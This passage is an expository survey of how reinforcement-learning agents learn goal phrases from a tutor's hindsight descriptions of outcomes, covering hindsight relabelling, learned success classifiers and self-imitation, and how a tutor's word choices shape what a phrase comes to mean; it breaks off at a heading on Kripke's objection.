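# Learning what goal words mean from a tutor's descriptions of what an agent has done

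## What it means to learn goals from descriptions of outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program in a simulated world, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. An engineer usually decides beforehand what earns the reward, and therefore what the agent's goals are. In some research, the agent instead acts first, an observer describes what it has brought about, and those descriptions become goals for it to practise.

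A trainer tells a robot arm to lift a jug from a table that also has a cup on it. The arm misses the jug and pushes the cup a few centimetres to the left. A person watching says "you moved the cup". The arm failed to do what it was told, but the same movements from the same starting position would have succeeded if the instruction had been "move the cup". The arm now has one worked example of how to do that.

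The tutor watches the agent and can be a person, a program or another model. An outcome is what an episode brought about, either the final arrangement of things on the table or the whole course of events, depending on the system. A description is the sentence the tutor then produces about the outcome. A phrase such as "move the cup" becomes a goal word once the agent can treat it as something to achieve, either because a person asks for it or because the agent picks it.

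### Relabelling without a speaker

An agent can treat a failure as a success at a different goal without using language. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

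To use that fact, the agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on both the current state of the world and the current goal. A single network can then choose actions for many goals. In the 2017 set-up, each goal g comes with a test that a state either passes or fails. The agent receives −1 at every step where the state fails the test and 0 where it passes. This reward is easy to specify but sparse, because an agent that never reaches the goal receives only −1 and cannot tell how close it came. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this problem with a row of n bits, in which each action flips one bit and the goal is to match a target row. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows. A standard deep learning algorithm solved the task up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

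In hindsight relabelling, the agent plays an episode under goal g and stores every step in a replay buffer, the collection of past experience it trains on. It then stores the same steps again, replacing g with a goal g′ that the episode did reach and recomputing the rewards to match. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do to the world. The same arm movements would have slid the cup the same way under any goal. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

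A simulated arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of reach, and carry a box to a point in the air. The base algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. Training on many goals also sped up learning even when the experimenters cared about only one of them.

All this depends on having g′ available. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume a given mapping m from states to goals, such that every state s satisfies the goal m(s). For the arm, a goal is a position for the object, and m returns the object's position. If the cup ends up at certain coordinates, the new goal is "cup at those coordinates", and nobody has to describe the outcome.

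### When the goal is a sentence

When goals are given in English instead of coordinates, m can no longer be written as a formula. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, observe that there is no obvious mapping from what an agent sees to an instruction in words, so relabelling needs an expert to describe the failed episodes. But sentences can express goals that a position cannot, such as fetching a ball that is not blue. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between a state, which can be observed, and the instruction that a robot's behaviour satisfied, which has to be inferred.

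Several descriptions can be true of the same episode. If an agent misses a jug and pushes a cup to the left, a tutor could truthfully say "you moved the cup", "you touched the cup", "you pushed the cup to the left" or "you missed the jug". *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a video game, where reaching a blue torch may also mean reaching the largest blue object. The choice of description determines which future episodes count as successes. A light tap is enough if the goal is to touch the cup. A push to the right succeeds if the goal is to move the cup, but fails if the goal is to push it to the left.

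Using the full state as the goal would avoid having to choose what to leave out, but the full state is too specific. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driving agent that has to avoid collisions. A vast number of camera images satisfy that goal, and no single image expresses it. A useful goal leaves out most of the state. When goals are coordinates, an engineer decides once what to leave out, whereas a tutor who describes outcomes in sentences decides again at the end of every episode.

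In *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021) write the tutor's choice as a describing probability, P(d | e), which is the probability that the tutor will use sentence d for outcome e. For the episode with the cup, a tutor might say "you moved the cup" six times in ten, "you pushed the cup" three times and "you touched the cup" once, and never mention the jug. The agent does not see these probabilities. It hears only one sentence each time it acts.

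### How a description differs from other teaching signals

People can teach a learning machine in several ways, and the literature is inconsistent in naming them. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) sort them partly by whether they concern future actions (guidance) or past ones (feedback). A description concerns past actions, as a reward or a correction does, but doesn't evaluate them. The practical difference is in what the tutor has to know.

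| Signal | At the table | When it comes | What the tutor must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Lift the jug" | Before the arm acts | Which outcome is wanted |
| Scalar reward | 0 | After an action or episode | Which outcome is wanted, and whether it came about |
| Correction | "Reach further right, then close the gripper" | After an attempt | Which outcome is wanted, and a better movement than the last one |
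| Demonstration | Steering the arm to the jug and up | Independently of any attempt | How to do the task, often with the arm's own controls |
| Description | "You moved the cup" | After an episode | What happened, and words for it |

A tutor can describe what a robot arm did without knowing what it was supposed to do, but a tutor who gives corrections or demonstrations must know the goal and be competent at the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour, and a demonstration as a sample of expert behaviour. Someone who has never operated a robot arm may be unable to provide either, but can still see that a cup moved. In *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) argue for learning from descriptions on the grounds that robot trajectories take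 much more effort to collect than sentences about them.

Descriptions are harder for an agent to learn from than demonstrations. A demonstration shows the right actions directly, whereas an agent that hears descriptions must learn the language and the task together. Nguyen and colleagues tested learning from descriptions on two problems, following written directions through a house and editing words with regular expressions (formal patterns for matching text). It beat learning from reward on both. Its final success rate was close to that of imitating demonstrations, four per cent lower on the word-editing problem, but it took roughly five to nine times as many training episodes to get there. The tutors were simulations built from existing datasets, so the figures measure only the learner's effort. Describing plausibly takes a human tutor almost no effort, but these experiments did not test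 that.

Descriptions are more useful than a bare reward because they show which parts of an attempt went right. Suppose the request is "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and the tutor's description is "turn right, walk to the bedroom". A reward of zero would mark the whole episode as a failure. The description gives the agent evidence about what "turn right" and "walk to" mean, which it can later combine with whatever it learns about kitchens. However, the tutor has to use words more or less as the people who later make requests will use them. If the tutor says "shift" and the users say "move", the agent learns to obey a word that its users don't use.

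Related work also uses "description" in a quite different sense. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) use it for statements about what is valuable, such as that green mushrooms tend to be tasty. They find that these statements help an agent more than instructions do when it has to act on its own for a long time. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts rules and constraints as descriptive feedback, such as a household rule about which cleaner to use on wood. Findings about these kinds of description do not carry over to descriptions of outcomes, because a sentence like "You moved the cup" doesn't indicate whether moving the cup was a good idea.

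### Why an agent that sets its own goals needs a tutor

So far, a trainer has been telling the arm to lift the jug. Developmental AI, a field that models machine learning on how children learn, tries to train agents without such orders. It focuses on the autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal"), which chooses its own goals and judges whether it has reached them.

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that a machine that decided what to do entirely by itself would be useless to people and perhaps dangerous, while one that had to be told what to do at every step would hardly count as intelligent. They propose letting the agent choose what to do from options that a tutor influences. They base this on guided play, in which a tutor joins a child's own exploration to make it more fruitful. Education researchers consider guided play more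 effective than strict instruction or leaving the child alone, but Sigaud and colleagues found no real counterpart to it in AI. Existing interactive methods relied too heavily on the tutor, who had to monitor progress and keep thinking up new tasks.

An agent can invent goals from its own senses, but those goals tend to be dull. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) argue that self-generated goals mostly amount to reproducing a target stimulus, such as a particular camera image, and rarely go beyond effects the agent has already experienced. A robot arm with such goals might spend days moving a cup to one precise position after another. A tutor who says "you moved the cup" groups all those positions together and points out the difference a person would care about. Colas and colleagues expect that agents brought up on human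 language will also pick up human norms and interests. This is a prediction in a paper that proposes a research programme, and whether it holds depends largely on what the tutors say.

*Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (Lair, Colas and colleagues, 2019) presents LE2, an early working version of this approach, tested on a simulated arm with tools and objects. The agent starts with no goals and no external reward. After each episode, the tutor states what the arm achieved, and the agent adds each new sentence to its list of goals. It also uses these sentences to train a reward function, a classifier that estimates whether a state satisfies a given goal, and uses it to score its own practice. Because the agent hears of a goal only after reaching it once, every goal on its list is feasible and the easy ones tend to come first. The agent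 mastered almost all of the 51 goals, but it learned the harder half more slowly than a comparison agent that had the true reward function.

The tutor in LE2, however, was a function with those 51 goals hard-coded in it, so the hand-written list had only moved from the agent to the tutor. Lair and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a person could in theory replace the function. The method saves people from writing lists only if that replacement works.

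### From states to sentences, 2017 to 2026

After the 2017 paper had relabelled episodes with states, Chan and colleagues relabelled them with sentences, which a program produced from a game's internal state. Cideron and colleagues trained a network to produce the sentences, using episodes in which the agent had happened to carry out its instruction. LE2 dropped instructions in the same year. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built a similar agent, IMAGINE, in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. It composed new goals from phrases it had heard. Nguyen and colleagues then trained agents on descriptions alone, and Misra and colleagues began the theoretical analysis. By 2026, large pretrained models were producing the descriptions. *AgentHER* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite a software agent's failed run as a request that the run satisfies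 and that a real user might plausibly have made, and a second model checks the claim. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) relabels the whole route, not just its end. Xu and colleagues apply a vision-language model, which can describe video in words, to a robot that should have put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead. On a physical arm, their method raised success from 0 to 56% within 160 attempts, while the same training without relabelling reached 22%.

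The describer has changed a great deal over these nine years, but the agent's use of the descriptions has changed much less. It takes the words as a name for what it has just done. Sigaud and colleagues checked IMAGINE against a list of what makes children teachable and found that it had no model of its tutor and did not reason about why a speaker would choose one sentence over another.

Whether a tutor's descriptions can be wrong depends on how success is measured, and two closely related papers measure it differently. Nguyen and colleagues use a separate measure of success that is hidden from the agent, so a tutor's descriptions can be wrong by that measure and mislead the agent. Misra and colleagues score the agent by the probability that the tutor would describe what the agent did with the same sentence the agent had received as an instruction. Under that score, "lift the jug" means whatever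 this tutor is most likely to call lifting the jug, so the tutor cannot be wrong about it.

Under either measure, the agent learns its goals only from the tutor's sentences, so the tutor's habits can affect what those goals mean. An agent whose tutor never mentions cups, or says "moved" only when something moves a long way, will learn different goals from one whose tutor remarks on everything, even if both tutors always tell the truth.

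## How a description is turned into training data

To train a neural network on a sentence like "you moved the cup", the agent must first turn it into something to predict or to copy. Researchers have used three main methods. In replay relabelling, the agent stores the episode again with the description as its goal and a reward of 1. With a learned reward function, the agent trains a classifier on the tutor's descriptions and uses it to score its attempts when it practises. In self-imitation, the agent trains itself to repeat the same actions whenever it receives that sentence as an instruction. The agent learns the meaning of "move the cup" as estimates of future reward in the first method, as a test for success in the second, and as probabilities of actions in the third.

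### Storing the description as the goal

ACTRCE, the method of Chan and colleagues, is a simple form of replay relabelling. The agent draws an instruction from a list of goals that its designers care about and tries to follow it. When the episode ends, the tutor, here a program, writes a sentence that is true of the final state. The agent then relabels the episode with this sentence as the goal, with a reward of 1 at the last step and 0 at every earlier step. It trains on random batches from the replay buffer.

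The network trained on these batches estimates a value Q(s, a, g), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s under goal g and acts well from then on. Training moves each estimate towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g), where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose a robot arm pushes the cup on its fourth step and γ is 0.9. Under "move the cup", the fourth action is worth 1, the third 0.9, the second 0.81 and the first about 0.73. When the agent is later given that instruction, it chooses the action with the highest value. It has no separate test for whether the cup has moved, so it has learned only which actions to prefer when given the phrase.

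Chan and colleagues found that the agent also needed descriptions of goals it had not reached, stored with a reward of 0. They tested this in a version of the video game Doom, where the agent has to walk up to objects. After the agent touches one, the program picks a different object in the room and an instruction that fits it, then checks that the instruction does not also fit the touched object. Without that check, an agent that had just reached a blue torch could receive a reward of 0 for "go to the torch".

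They report that these examples were necessary but don't explain why. A likely reason is that an agent rewarded under every description it hears can ignore the words. If an arm has only stored "move the cup" and "move the jug" with a reward of 1, it could learn that moving anything satisfies either sentence. Storing a reward of 0 for "move the jug" after the cup has moved rules this out.

The Doom agent saw only the screen image and could turn left, turn right or walk forward. With seven objects scattered around the room, it carried out 80% of instructions such as "go to the green torch", against 8% for the same algorithm without descriptions. It carried out 97% of two-part instructions, such as "go to the red torch and go to the pillar", against about 12% without descriptions. The two-part test had only five objects, in a row in front of the agent, so the higher figure does not mean that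 two-part goals are easier. All these results are averages of only two training runs.

How the network received the sentence also mattered. In the main version, it read the sentence word by word. In another, each sentence was a single arbitrary symbol, so "go to the red torch" had no more in common with "go to the blue torch" than with any other instruction. Success on single-object instructions was again 80%, but success on two-part instructions fell to 24%. An agent that reads words can apply what it learns about "torch" to every sentence containing the word, whereas an agent given symbols has to learn each combination separately. The word-reading agent also carried out 83% of two-part instructions it had not seen in training.

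A third version of the agent used a sentence encoder already trained on other text. When Chan and colleagues replaced a word in each single-object instruction with a synonym, such as "lantern" for "torch", this agent still succeeded 66% of the time. The tutor had never used those synonyms, so their meaning must have come partly from the encoder's earlier training.

### Describing a change

ACTRCE's tutor in Doom describes where the agent ended up. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019), the tutor instead describes what an action changed. The agent pushes coloured objects around a simulated surface. Before and after every push, a program checks a list of statements about how the objects are arranged. Ψ(s, g) is 1 if statement g is true in state s and 0 if it is false. The new goals for a push are all the statements it made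 true, which are those with Ψ(s, g) = 0 before the push and Ψ(s′, g) = 1 after it. If the red ball was already to the right of the blue one, the statement describing that arrangement is not one of the new goals.

Jiang and colleagues call this hindsight instruction relabelling. The instructions are worded as questions, for example "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?", and the agent's task is to make the answer yes. Earlier pushes also get some credit. The agent randomly picks later steps where a statement became true and stores the current push under that statement, with a smaller reward the later the step comes. They concede that this reward is usually not the true value of the push, but it was good enough for learning.

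The agent completed about 21 instructions per 100-step episode, both on instructions it had trained on and on a random set it had not. An agent that received the same information in a code without word structure completed about 6. A harder test used only instructions with "red" in the first half, all of which had been excluded from training. The word-reading agent completed about 8 of these per episode, and the other agent completed fewer than 1. Learning was much worse without relabelling.

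Jiang and colleagues expanded 600 instructions into more than 10,000 by rewording them, and the agent that read words learned faster. When they instead gave each instruction several interchangeable symbols, the agent that learned from symbols did worse, although it had no new tasks to learn. This difference matters when the tutor is human, because people rarely describe the same event in the same words.

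Whenever a push moved an object, the version of the agent that worked from images also stored the object's name alone, such as "large rubber red ball", as a goal with reward 1. This was meant to help the agent learn about objects. It also made the noun phrase an instruction to move the object, which is not what the phrase means in English.

### Where the hindsight sentence comes from

The programs in ACTRCE and in Jiang and colleagues' experiments could read the exact state of the simulation. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) compared such a program with a describer that the agent trains for itself. A simulated robot arm had to touch one of two objects, following instructions such as "reach the green cube". If the arm touched the wrong object, the agent relabelled the episode.

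In one condition, the coded program supplied the correct sentence. In the other, a network predicted the sentence from the sequence of states, after training on episodes in which the arm had done what it was told. With this second method, the tutor only has to confirm successes, and the agent works out how to describe its failures. Cideron and colleagues had already used the same principle in a grid world.

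The hardest setting had nine colours, three shapes and 81 instructions. The agent with the self-trained describer reached a success rate of about 0.65, compared with 0.4 without relabelling and 0.3 with the program's correct sentences. The self-trained describer led to better results even though it got only 70 to 85% of words right across the tasks, while the correct descriptions seem to have lowered the success rate. The two sources of descriptions gave similar results in the three easier settings, so the evidence for this difference comes from one setting, with five runs per method.

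Röder and colleagues suggest that the predicted sentences were more varied and that their errors made the policy more robust. They did not test either explanation. They also point out that the policy may have linked "reach the green cube" to the right cube but moved the arm badly, in which case treating the episode as a good example of "reach the blue cube" disturbs what it has learned. But that objection applies to both sources of sentences, so it cannot explain the difference on its own.

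The choice of steps to relabel also had a large effect. With the coded program, attaching the sentence to steps from the moment of contact onwards worked at least twice as well as attaching it to the contact and the steps just before it. The usefulness of a correct description can therefore depend on which part of the episode the agent attaches it to.

### Learning a test for success

In replay relabelling, something outside the agent still decides whether a sentence is true of a state. An agent that practises alone needs its own way to test this. LE2, by Lair and colleagues, learned such a test from descriptions, and IMAGINE, by Colas and colleagues, used one to judge whether it had reached goals that no tutor had mentioned.

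IMAGINE controls a hand in a flat simulated world. The hand can move around, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types. A small grammar with the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow" generates 256 achievable goals, such as "grasp red cat" or "grow any animal". The tutor, another program, uses 192 of these sentences and never says the other 64, which serve as the test. The loop runs as follows:

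1. The agent picks a goal sentence that it has heard or made up. The tutor sets up a scene containing the objects named in the goal and any supplies needed.
2. The agent acts and stores each state, action and next state, with no goal attached.
3. The tutor gives every description in its vocabulary that is true of the final state, for example "you grasp red door". The agent removes "you" and adds any new sentence to its list of goals.
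4. The agent pairs the final state with each sentence it has just heard and labels these pairs 1. It also pairs the state with every sentence on its list that it did not hear, and labels those 0.
5. Every 1,200 episodes, it retrains a classifier on the labelled pairs.
6. To train its policy, it takes steps from old episodes, runs 40 candidate goals through the classifier for each step, and chooses goals so that about half of the training steps carry a positive reward.

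The agent infers what it did not do from what the tutor leaves out. If the list contains "grasp red door" and "grasp blue lamp", and the tutor mentions only the door, the agent infers that it did not grasp a blue lamp. This inference is safe because the tutor gives every true description that its vocabulary allows. Because most sentences are false of most states, the agent balances the training batches so that a fifth of the examples for each sentence are positive.

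The classifier turns the sentence into weights that emphasise certain features of an object, such as its colour or how much it has grown since the episode began. It then scores each object i separately, giving a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and counts the goal as reached if any rᵢ exceeds 0.5. For "grasp red cat", scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 would mean success. The meaning of the sentence is the set of states that pass this test.

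A classifier can apply a single description to many episodes, whereas replay relabelling uses it to change the label on one. An arm that hears "you moved the cup" for the first time today can go through last week's episodes and find other times the cup moved, even though nobody described them. In IMAGINE, the tutor's sentences affect the policy only as goals to try and through the classifier's judgements, so any classifier error carries over into what the agent practises.

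### Making up new goals

IMAGINE can also practise sentences that it has put together itself, because it has its own classifier to judge whether it has succeeded. It looks for pairs of known sentences that differ by one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", and treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If "grasp green tree" is also a known sentence, IMAGINE can make up "grow green tree" and practise it.

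From the tutor's 192 sentences, this procedure produces 136 new ones, including 56 of the 64 test goals. The eight missing goals all contain "flower", a word the agent has never heard and so cannot recombine. Other new sentences are ungrammatical, such as "go bottom top", or describe something impossible, such as "grow red lamp", although the agent did bring supplies to pieces of furniture.

Agents that made up goals succeeded at 76% of attempts on the test goals, against 51% for agents that did not, over ten training runs each. The success rate on the tutor's own sentences was about 95%. Practice on random strings of known words gave no significant improvement, so the benefit came from the content of the new goals and not just their number. Many of the test goals involved growing plants, which the tutor never described.

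The gain also depended on the policy network's design. With a network that processed the whole scene at once instead of each object separately, success on test goals was 15% with made-up goals and 17% without. The classifier also did worse when it did not process objects separately. In a separate test, its F1 score, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, fell from 0.98 to 0.60 on the tutor's sentences and from 0.64 to 0.22 on the held-out ones. The ability to judge a new sentence therefore depended a good deal on the designers' assumption that the world consists of separate objects with shared features. Even with that assumption, the classifier was much less reliable on new sentences than on familiar ones.

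### Imitating one's own behaviour

In self-imitation, the agent treats its own episode as a demonstration of the task in the description. If d is the description and the episode consists of states sₜ and actions aₜ, training raises the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ, d), where π is the policy's probability of choosing an action. This is ordinary supervised learning with the agent's own actions as the correct answers, and it needs neither a value estimate nor a test for success. Nguyen and colleagues trained their agents from descriptions this way.

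Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied the idea to a language model. They call their method Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, a name Jiang and colleagues had used for something different. The model receives a question together with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A script compares its answer with the answer key. If the answer is right, the instruction stays. If it is wrong, the script changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", which the answer does satisfy. The model then trains on the resulting pairs of instructions and answers.

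The script's descriptions distinguish only two kinds of outcome, but they were still useful. On 12 reasoning tasks, FLAN-T5-large, a small model by today's standards, averaged about 27% before this training and 68% after it. An otherwise identical method that discarded wrong answers reached about 56%, so the relabelled failures added about 11 percentage points. A standard reinforcement learning method, which rewarded correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, reached about 35%.

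Plain self-imitation gives the model no signal that an answer does not fit an instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a contrastive term to the training objective, which trains the model to make each answer more probable under its own question-and-instruction pair than under the others in the batch. This provides some negative evidence, because an answer written for one pair is treated as a poor answer to the others. Zhang and colleagues did not report results without this term, so its contribution is unknown.

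Removing a term that keeps the model's answers varied cut accuracy on a task about geometric shapes from 90% to 47%. Variety matters here because the model learns only from answers it has produced. On sorting words alphabetically, the model started at about 1% accuracy. Training this way raised that to only 3%, while ordinary supervised training on the correct answers reached 25%.

### What each method can learn

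Suppose an arm usually moves the cup by a clumsy route, swinging round the jug first, and only occasionally pushes it directly. The tutor says "you moved the cup" either way, so self-imitation reproduces the mixture. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the probability of an episode e under instruction d becomes proportional to P₀(e) × P(d | e), where P₀(e) is how often the agent behaved that way before and P(d | e) is the probability that the tutor describes e as d. If nine in ten of the episodes that received the description used the clumsy route, nine in ten of the responses to "move the cup" will use it too.

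An agent that learns values would learn to prefer the direct push. With a discount of 0.9, the first action has a value of 0.81 in a three-step success and about 0.39 in a ten-step success. The agent can also combine parts of different episodes. If one episode brought the arm next to the cup and another began there and pushed it, the value of the push can spread back to the approach, even though the arm has never done both in a row. This applies to replay relabelling and to agents that use a learned reward function, since both normally train the policy by reinforcement learning.

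| | Replay relabelling | Learned reward function | Self-imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the meaning sits | Value estimates for actions, given the sentence | A classifier that accepts or rejects states | Probabilities of actions, given the sentence |
| Negative evidence | Goals that the tutor names as not reached | Known sentences that the tutor did not use | None, unless a contrastive term supplies it |
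| A new sentence | The agent can try it but cannot check the result | The agent can try it and check the result, with errors | The agent can try it but cannot check the result |
| Relation to past behaviour | Can improve on it | Can improve on it | Mostly repeats it |

The classifier looks best in this comparison, but it also depends most on what the tutor doesn't say. If the tutor overlooks a true description, an agent in IMAGINE's position wrongly records a 0 for it, whereas self-imitation has one fewer example. Self-imitation is also the easiest method to add to an existing model, because it uses the same kind of training that produced the model.

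### What later systems kept

Recent systems still relabel attempts, but they use pretrained models instead of hand-coded describers. In the robot experiments of Xu and colleagues, a vision-language model processes a failed attempt and either writes an instruction that the attempt satisfied, using a list of the objects present, or outputs that nothing meaningful happened. If it writes an instruction, a separate query scores every attempt in the same group against that instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if unclear.

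Xu and colleagues also use the negative evidence that Chan and colleagues had found necessary, but they compare several outcomes with one sentence, whereas ACTRCE compares one outcome with several sentences. Their scoring query serves the same purpose as IMAGINE's classifier, except that the model that does the scoring did not learn its words from this robot's tutor.

Changing the instruction causes a technical problem that ACTRCE did not have. Xu and colleagues use a learning algorithm designed for actions that the policy chose under the instruction used in training, but the robot was following a different one. The exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one, and multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. Over a long episode the product gets close to zero, with a median of about 2 trillionths. Xu and colleagues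 therefore use only the current step's ratio, whose median was 0.94, and accept a small bias.

In simulation, the method needed about a fifth as many attempts to match the final performance of training without relabelling. The robot never managed to "close the microwave" at first, but with the method it reached 60% success, while training without relabelling stayed at zero. The relabelled attempts included "pull the microwave door open", the opposite of the task. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the robot reused what it had learned about the door.

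The judge can also be a simple measure of similarity. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a transcript of what an agent did in the game Craftax and proposes instructions that the agent might have been following. A pretrained encoder turns instructions into lists of numbers, and an instruction counts as carried out when its numbers are close enough to those for the latest step. This test uses a threshold, as IMAGINE's does, but the agent doesn't learn the test from a tutor. The language model's proposals were sometimes inaccurate, so the researchers added instructions generated by fixed rules. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* also adds a verification step after a model has written the instruction.

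*CoachSI* (2026) uses a method related to self-imitation but does not train the robot to copy actions. A coach guides the robot through a task with a series of shorter instructions. The system keeps the successful attempts and replaces all the coaching with the overall task instruction. Because the actions came from the robot's own policy, they teach it nothing new about how to move. *CoachSI* therefore freezes the part of the network that produces actions and trains only the part that predicts what the camera will see next, so that the robot learns what the whole task looks like when it goes well.

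## What a goal word comes to mean for the agent

An agent can learn a phrase like "move the cup" from a tutor's descriptions in at least three senses. On the truth reading, the phrase means all the outcomes it is true of. On the description reading, it means the outcome the tutor would be most likely to describe with it. On the history reading, it means the mixture of the agent's outcomes that the tutor has described with it so far.

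### One phrase, three outcomes

Suppose that on each attempt, a robot arm either nudges a cup by 1 cm, slides it across the table, or slides it across the table and knocks over a jug on the way. "You moved the cup" is true in all three cases, but the tutor gives only one sentence per episode. She usually describes the nudge as "you touched the cup" and the accident as "you knocked over the jug".

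| Outcome | Is "you moved the cup" true? | How often the tutor says it, P(d \| e) | How often the arm does it, P(e) | Share of the episodes with this description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge of 1 cm | Yes | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Slide across the table | Yes | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Slide, with the jug knocked over | Yes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

On the truth reading, all three outcomes are equally good ways to move the cup. An agent with discounted rewards, which favour quick successes, would choose the nudge.

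On the description reading, only the tutor's probabilities matter. The highest is 0.60, for a clean slide, so the agent should slide the cup cleanly every time, no matter how rarely it has done so before.

The history reading also depends on how often the arm does each thing. In 1,000 episodes, the arm nudges the cup 800 times, and the tutor says "you moved the cup" after 40 of them. It slides the cup cleanly 150 times, and she says it after 90. It knocks over the jug 50 times, and she says it after 5. Of the 135 episodes with this description, about 30% are nudges, 67% are clean slides and 4% are accidents. An agent that imitates these episodes will nudge the cup about 30% of the time when someone asks it to move the cup, although the tutor describes only 5% of nudges that way.

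If the tutor is exhaustive and states every true description that her vocabulary allows, the describing probability is 1 for all three outcomes, so the description reading matches the truth reading. IMAGINE, the agent that makes up its own goals, had a tutor like this. If a similar classifier learned from the selective tutor in the table, without rebalancing its examples, its scores would approach 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10. With a pass mark of 0.5, it would accept only the clean slide. The same learning method can therefore give a phrase different meanings under different tutors, even if neither tutor says anything false.

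### Success as the tutor's most likely words

Misra and colleagues define success by how the tutor would describe the agent's response. For an instruction x, a context s (such as the layout of a house) and a response y (such as a route through it), the agent's hidden reward is P(x | y, s), the probability that the tutor would describe the response with that instruction. The best response maximizes this probability, and the agent's regret is the total difference, over all rounds, between the best response's reward and its own.

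For "move the cup", the agent's regret is 0 for a clean slide, 0.55 for a nudge and 0.50 for knocking over the jug. By this measure, knocking over the jug is slightly better than the nudge, although most people who wanted a cup moved would rather have it 1 cm away than have a jug on the floor. The score measures how well the sentence describes the outcome, not how much anyone would mind it. This matters only if something blocks the clean slide and the arm has to choose between nudging the cup and knocking over the jug.

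Misra and colleagues considered two alternatives. One was the logarithm of the probability, but then a single response that the tutor would never describe with the instruction makes the regret infinite, however well the agent does afterwards. The other was P(y | x, s), the probability of the response given the instruction. That requires a prior probability for each response, before anyone has described it, which they note can be hard to obtain.

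The history reading does need a prior. Nguyen and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which makes P(e | d) proportional to P(e) × P(d | e). Ideally, P(e) would be how often each outcome would occur if a perfect agent carried out the requests people actually make, rather than how often it occurs in the learner's clumsy attempts. Suppose people at this table nearly always want things moved a good distance, so that a perfect agent would nudge the cup 10% of the time, slide it cleanly 90% and never touch the jug. With the same tutor, nudges would then make up about 1% of the meaning of "move the cup", instead of 30%.

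Nobody knows these ideal frequencies when training begins, so Nguyen and colleagues start with a rough set of plausible behaviours, such as routes that avoid collisions and loops. They gradually replace it with what the agent does when it tries to follow requests. If most people ask for the kitchen, the agent ends up mostly practising routes that end there.

Repeated practice can also bring the history reading closer to the description reading. Suppose the arm only ever receives the request "move the cup", and after each round it retrains on only the new episodes that the tutor described that way. Nudges fall from 80% of its behaviour to 30%, then to 3.5% and then to 0.3%. Each round weights every outcome's share again by the probability that the tutor gives it that description, so the outcome with the highest probability comes to dominate. An agent that also keeps training on its old episodes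 changes more slowly.

This only works if the arm sometimes produces the best outcome. If it had never slid the cup cleanly, it could learn only from nudges and accidents. The tutor is twice as likely to say "you moved the cup" after an accident as after a nudge, so the odds of an accident would double every round. If the arm started with 16 nudges for every accident, it would knock over the jug in about 94% of its attempts after eight rounds, even though everything the tutor said was true.

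### Standards and quirks

Nobody told the arm to keep the jug upright. Before training, it knocked the jug over in a quarter of the episodes where the cup crossed the table, but in only one in 19 of the crossings that earned "you moved the cup". An agent that imitates the episodes with that description knocks the jug over less often, and one that follows the description reading avoids the jug altogether. The tutor has passed on a standard she may never have thought to state. On the truth reading, someone would have to add "and leave the jug standing" as a separate goal.

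The agent picks up the tutor's quirks in the same way. She rarely calls a 1 cm nudge a move, perhaps because she thinks it is too small to count, a standard other people might share. Or she may be sitting too far away to notice it. The agent can't tell which, because it hears the same sentences equally often in both cases.

What a goal word comes to mean also depends on which other words the tutor has available. When she gives only one sentence per episode, the probabilities of all the sentences she might use for an outcome add up to 1, so a specific word takes probability away from a general one. Suppose she describes a push as "you pushed the cup" seven times in ten and as "you moved the cup" twice. She has no convenient verb for dragging the cup by its handle, so she describes that as "you moved the cup" eight times in ten. On the description reading, an agent asked to "move the cup" should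 always drag it by the handle, even though the tutor would be just as happy with a push, because the general word has come to mean whatever the specific words don't cover. The history reading reduces this effect because some pushes stay in the mixture.

### Kripke's objection

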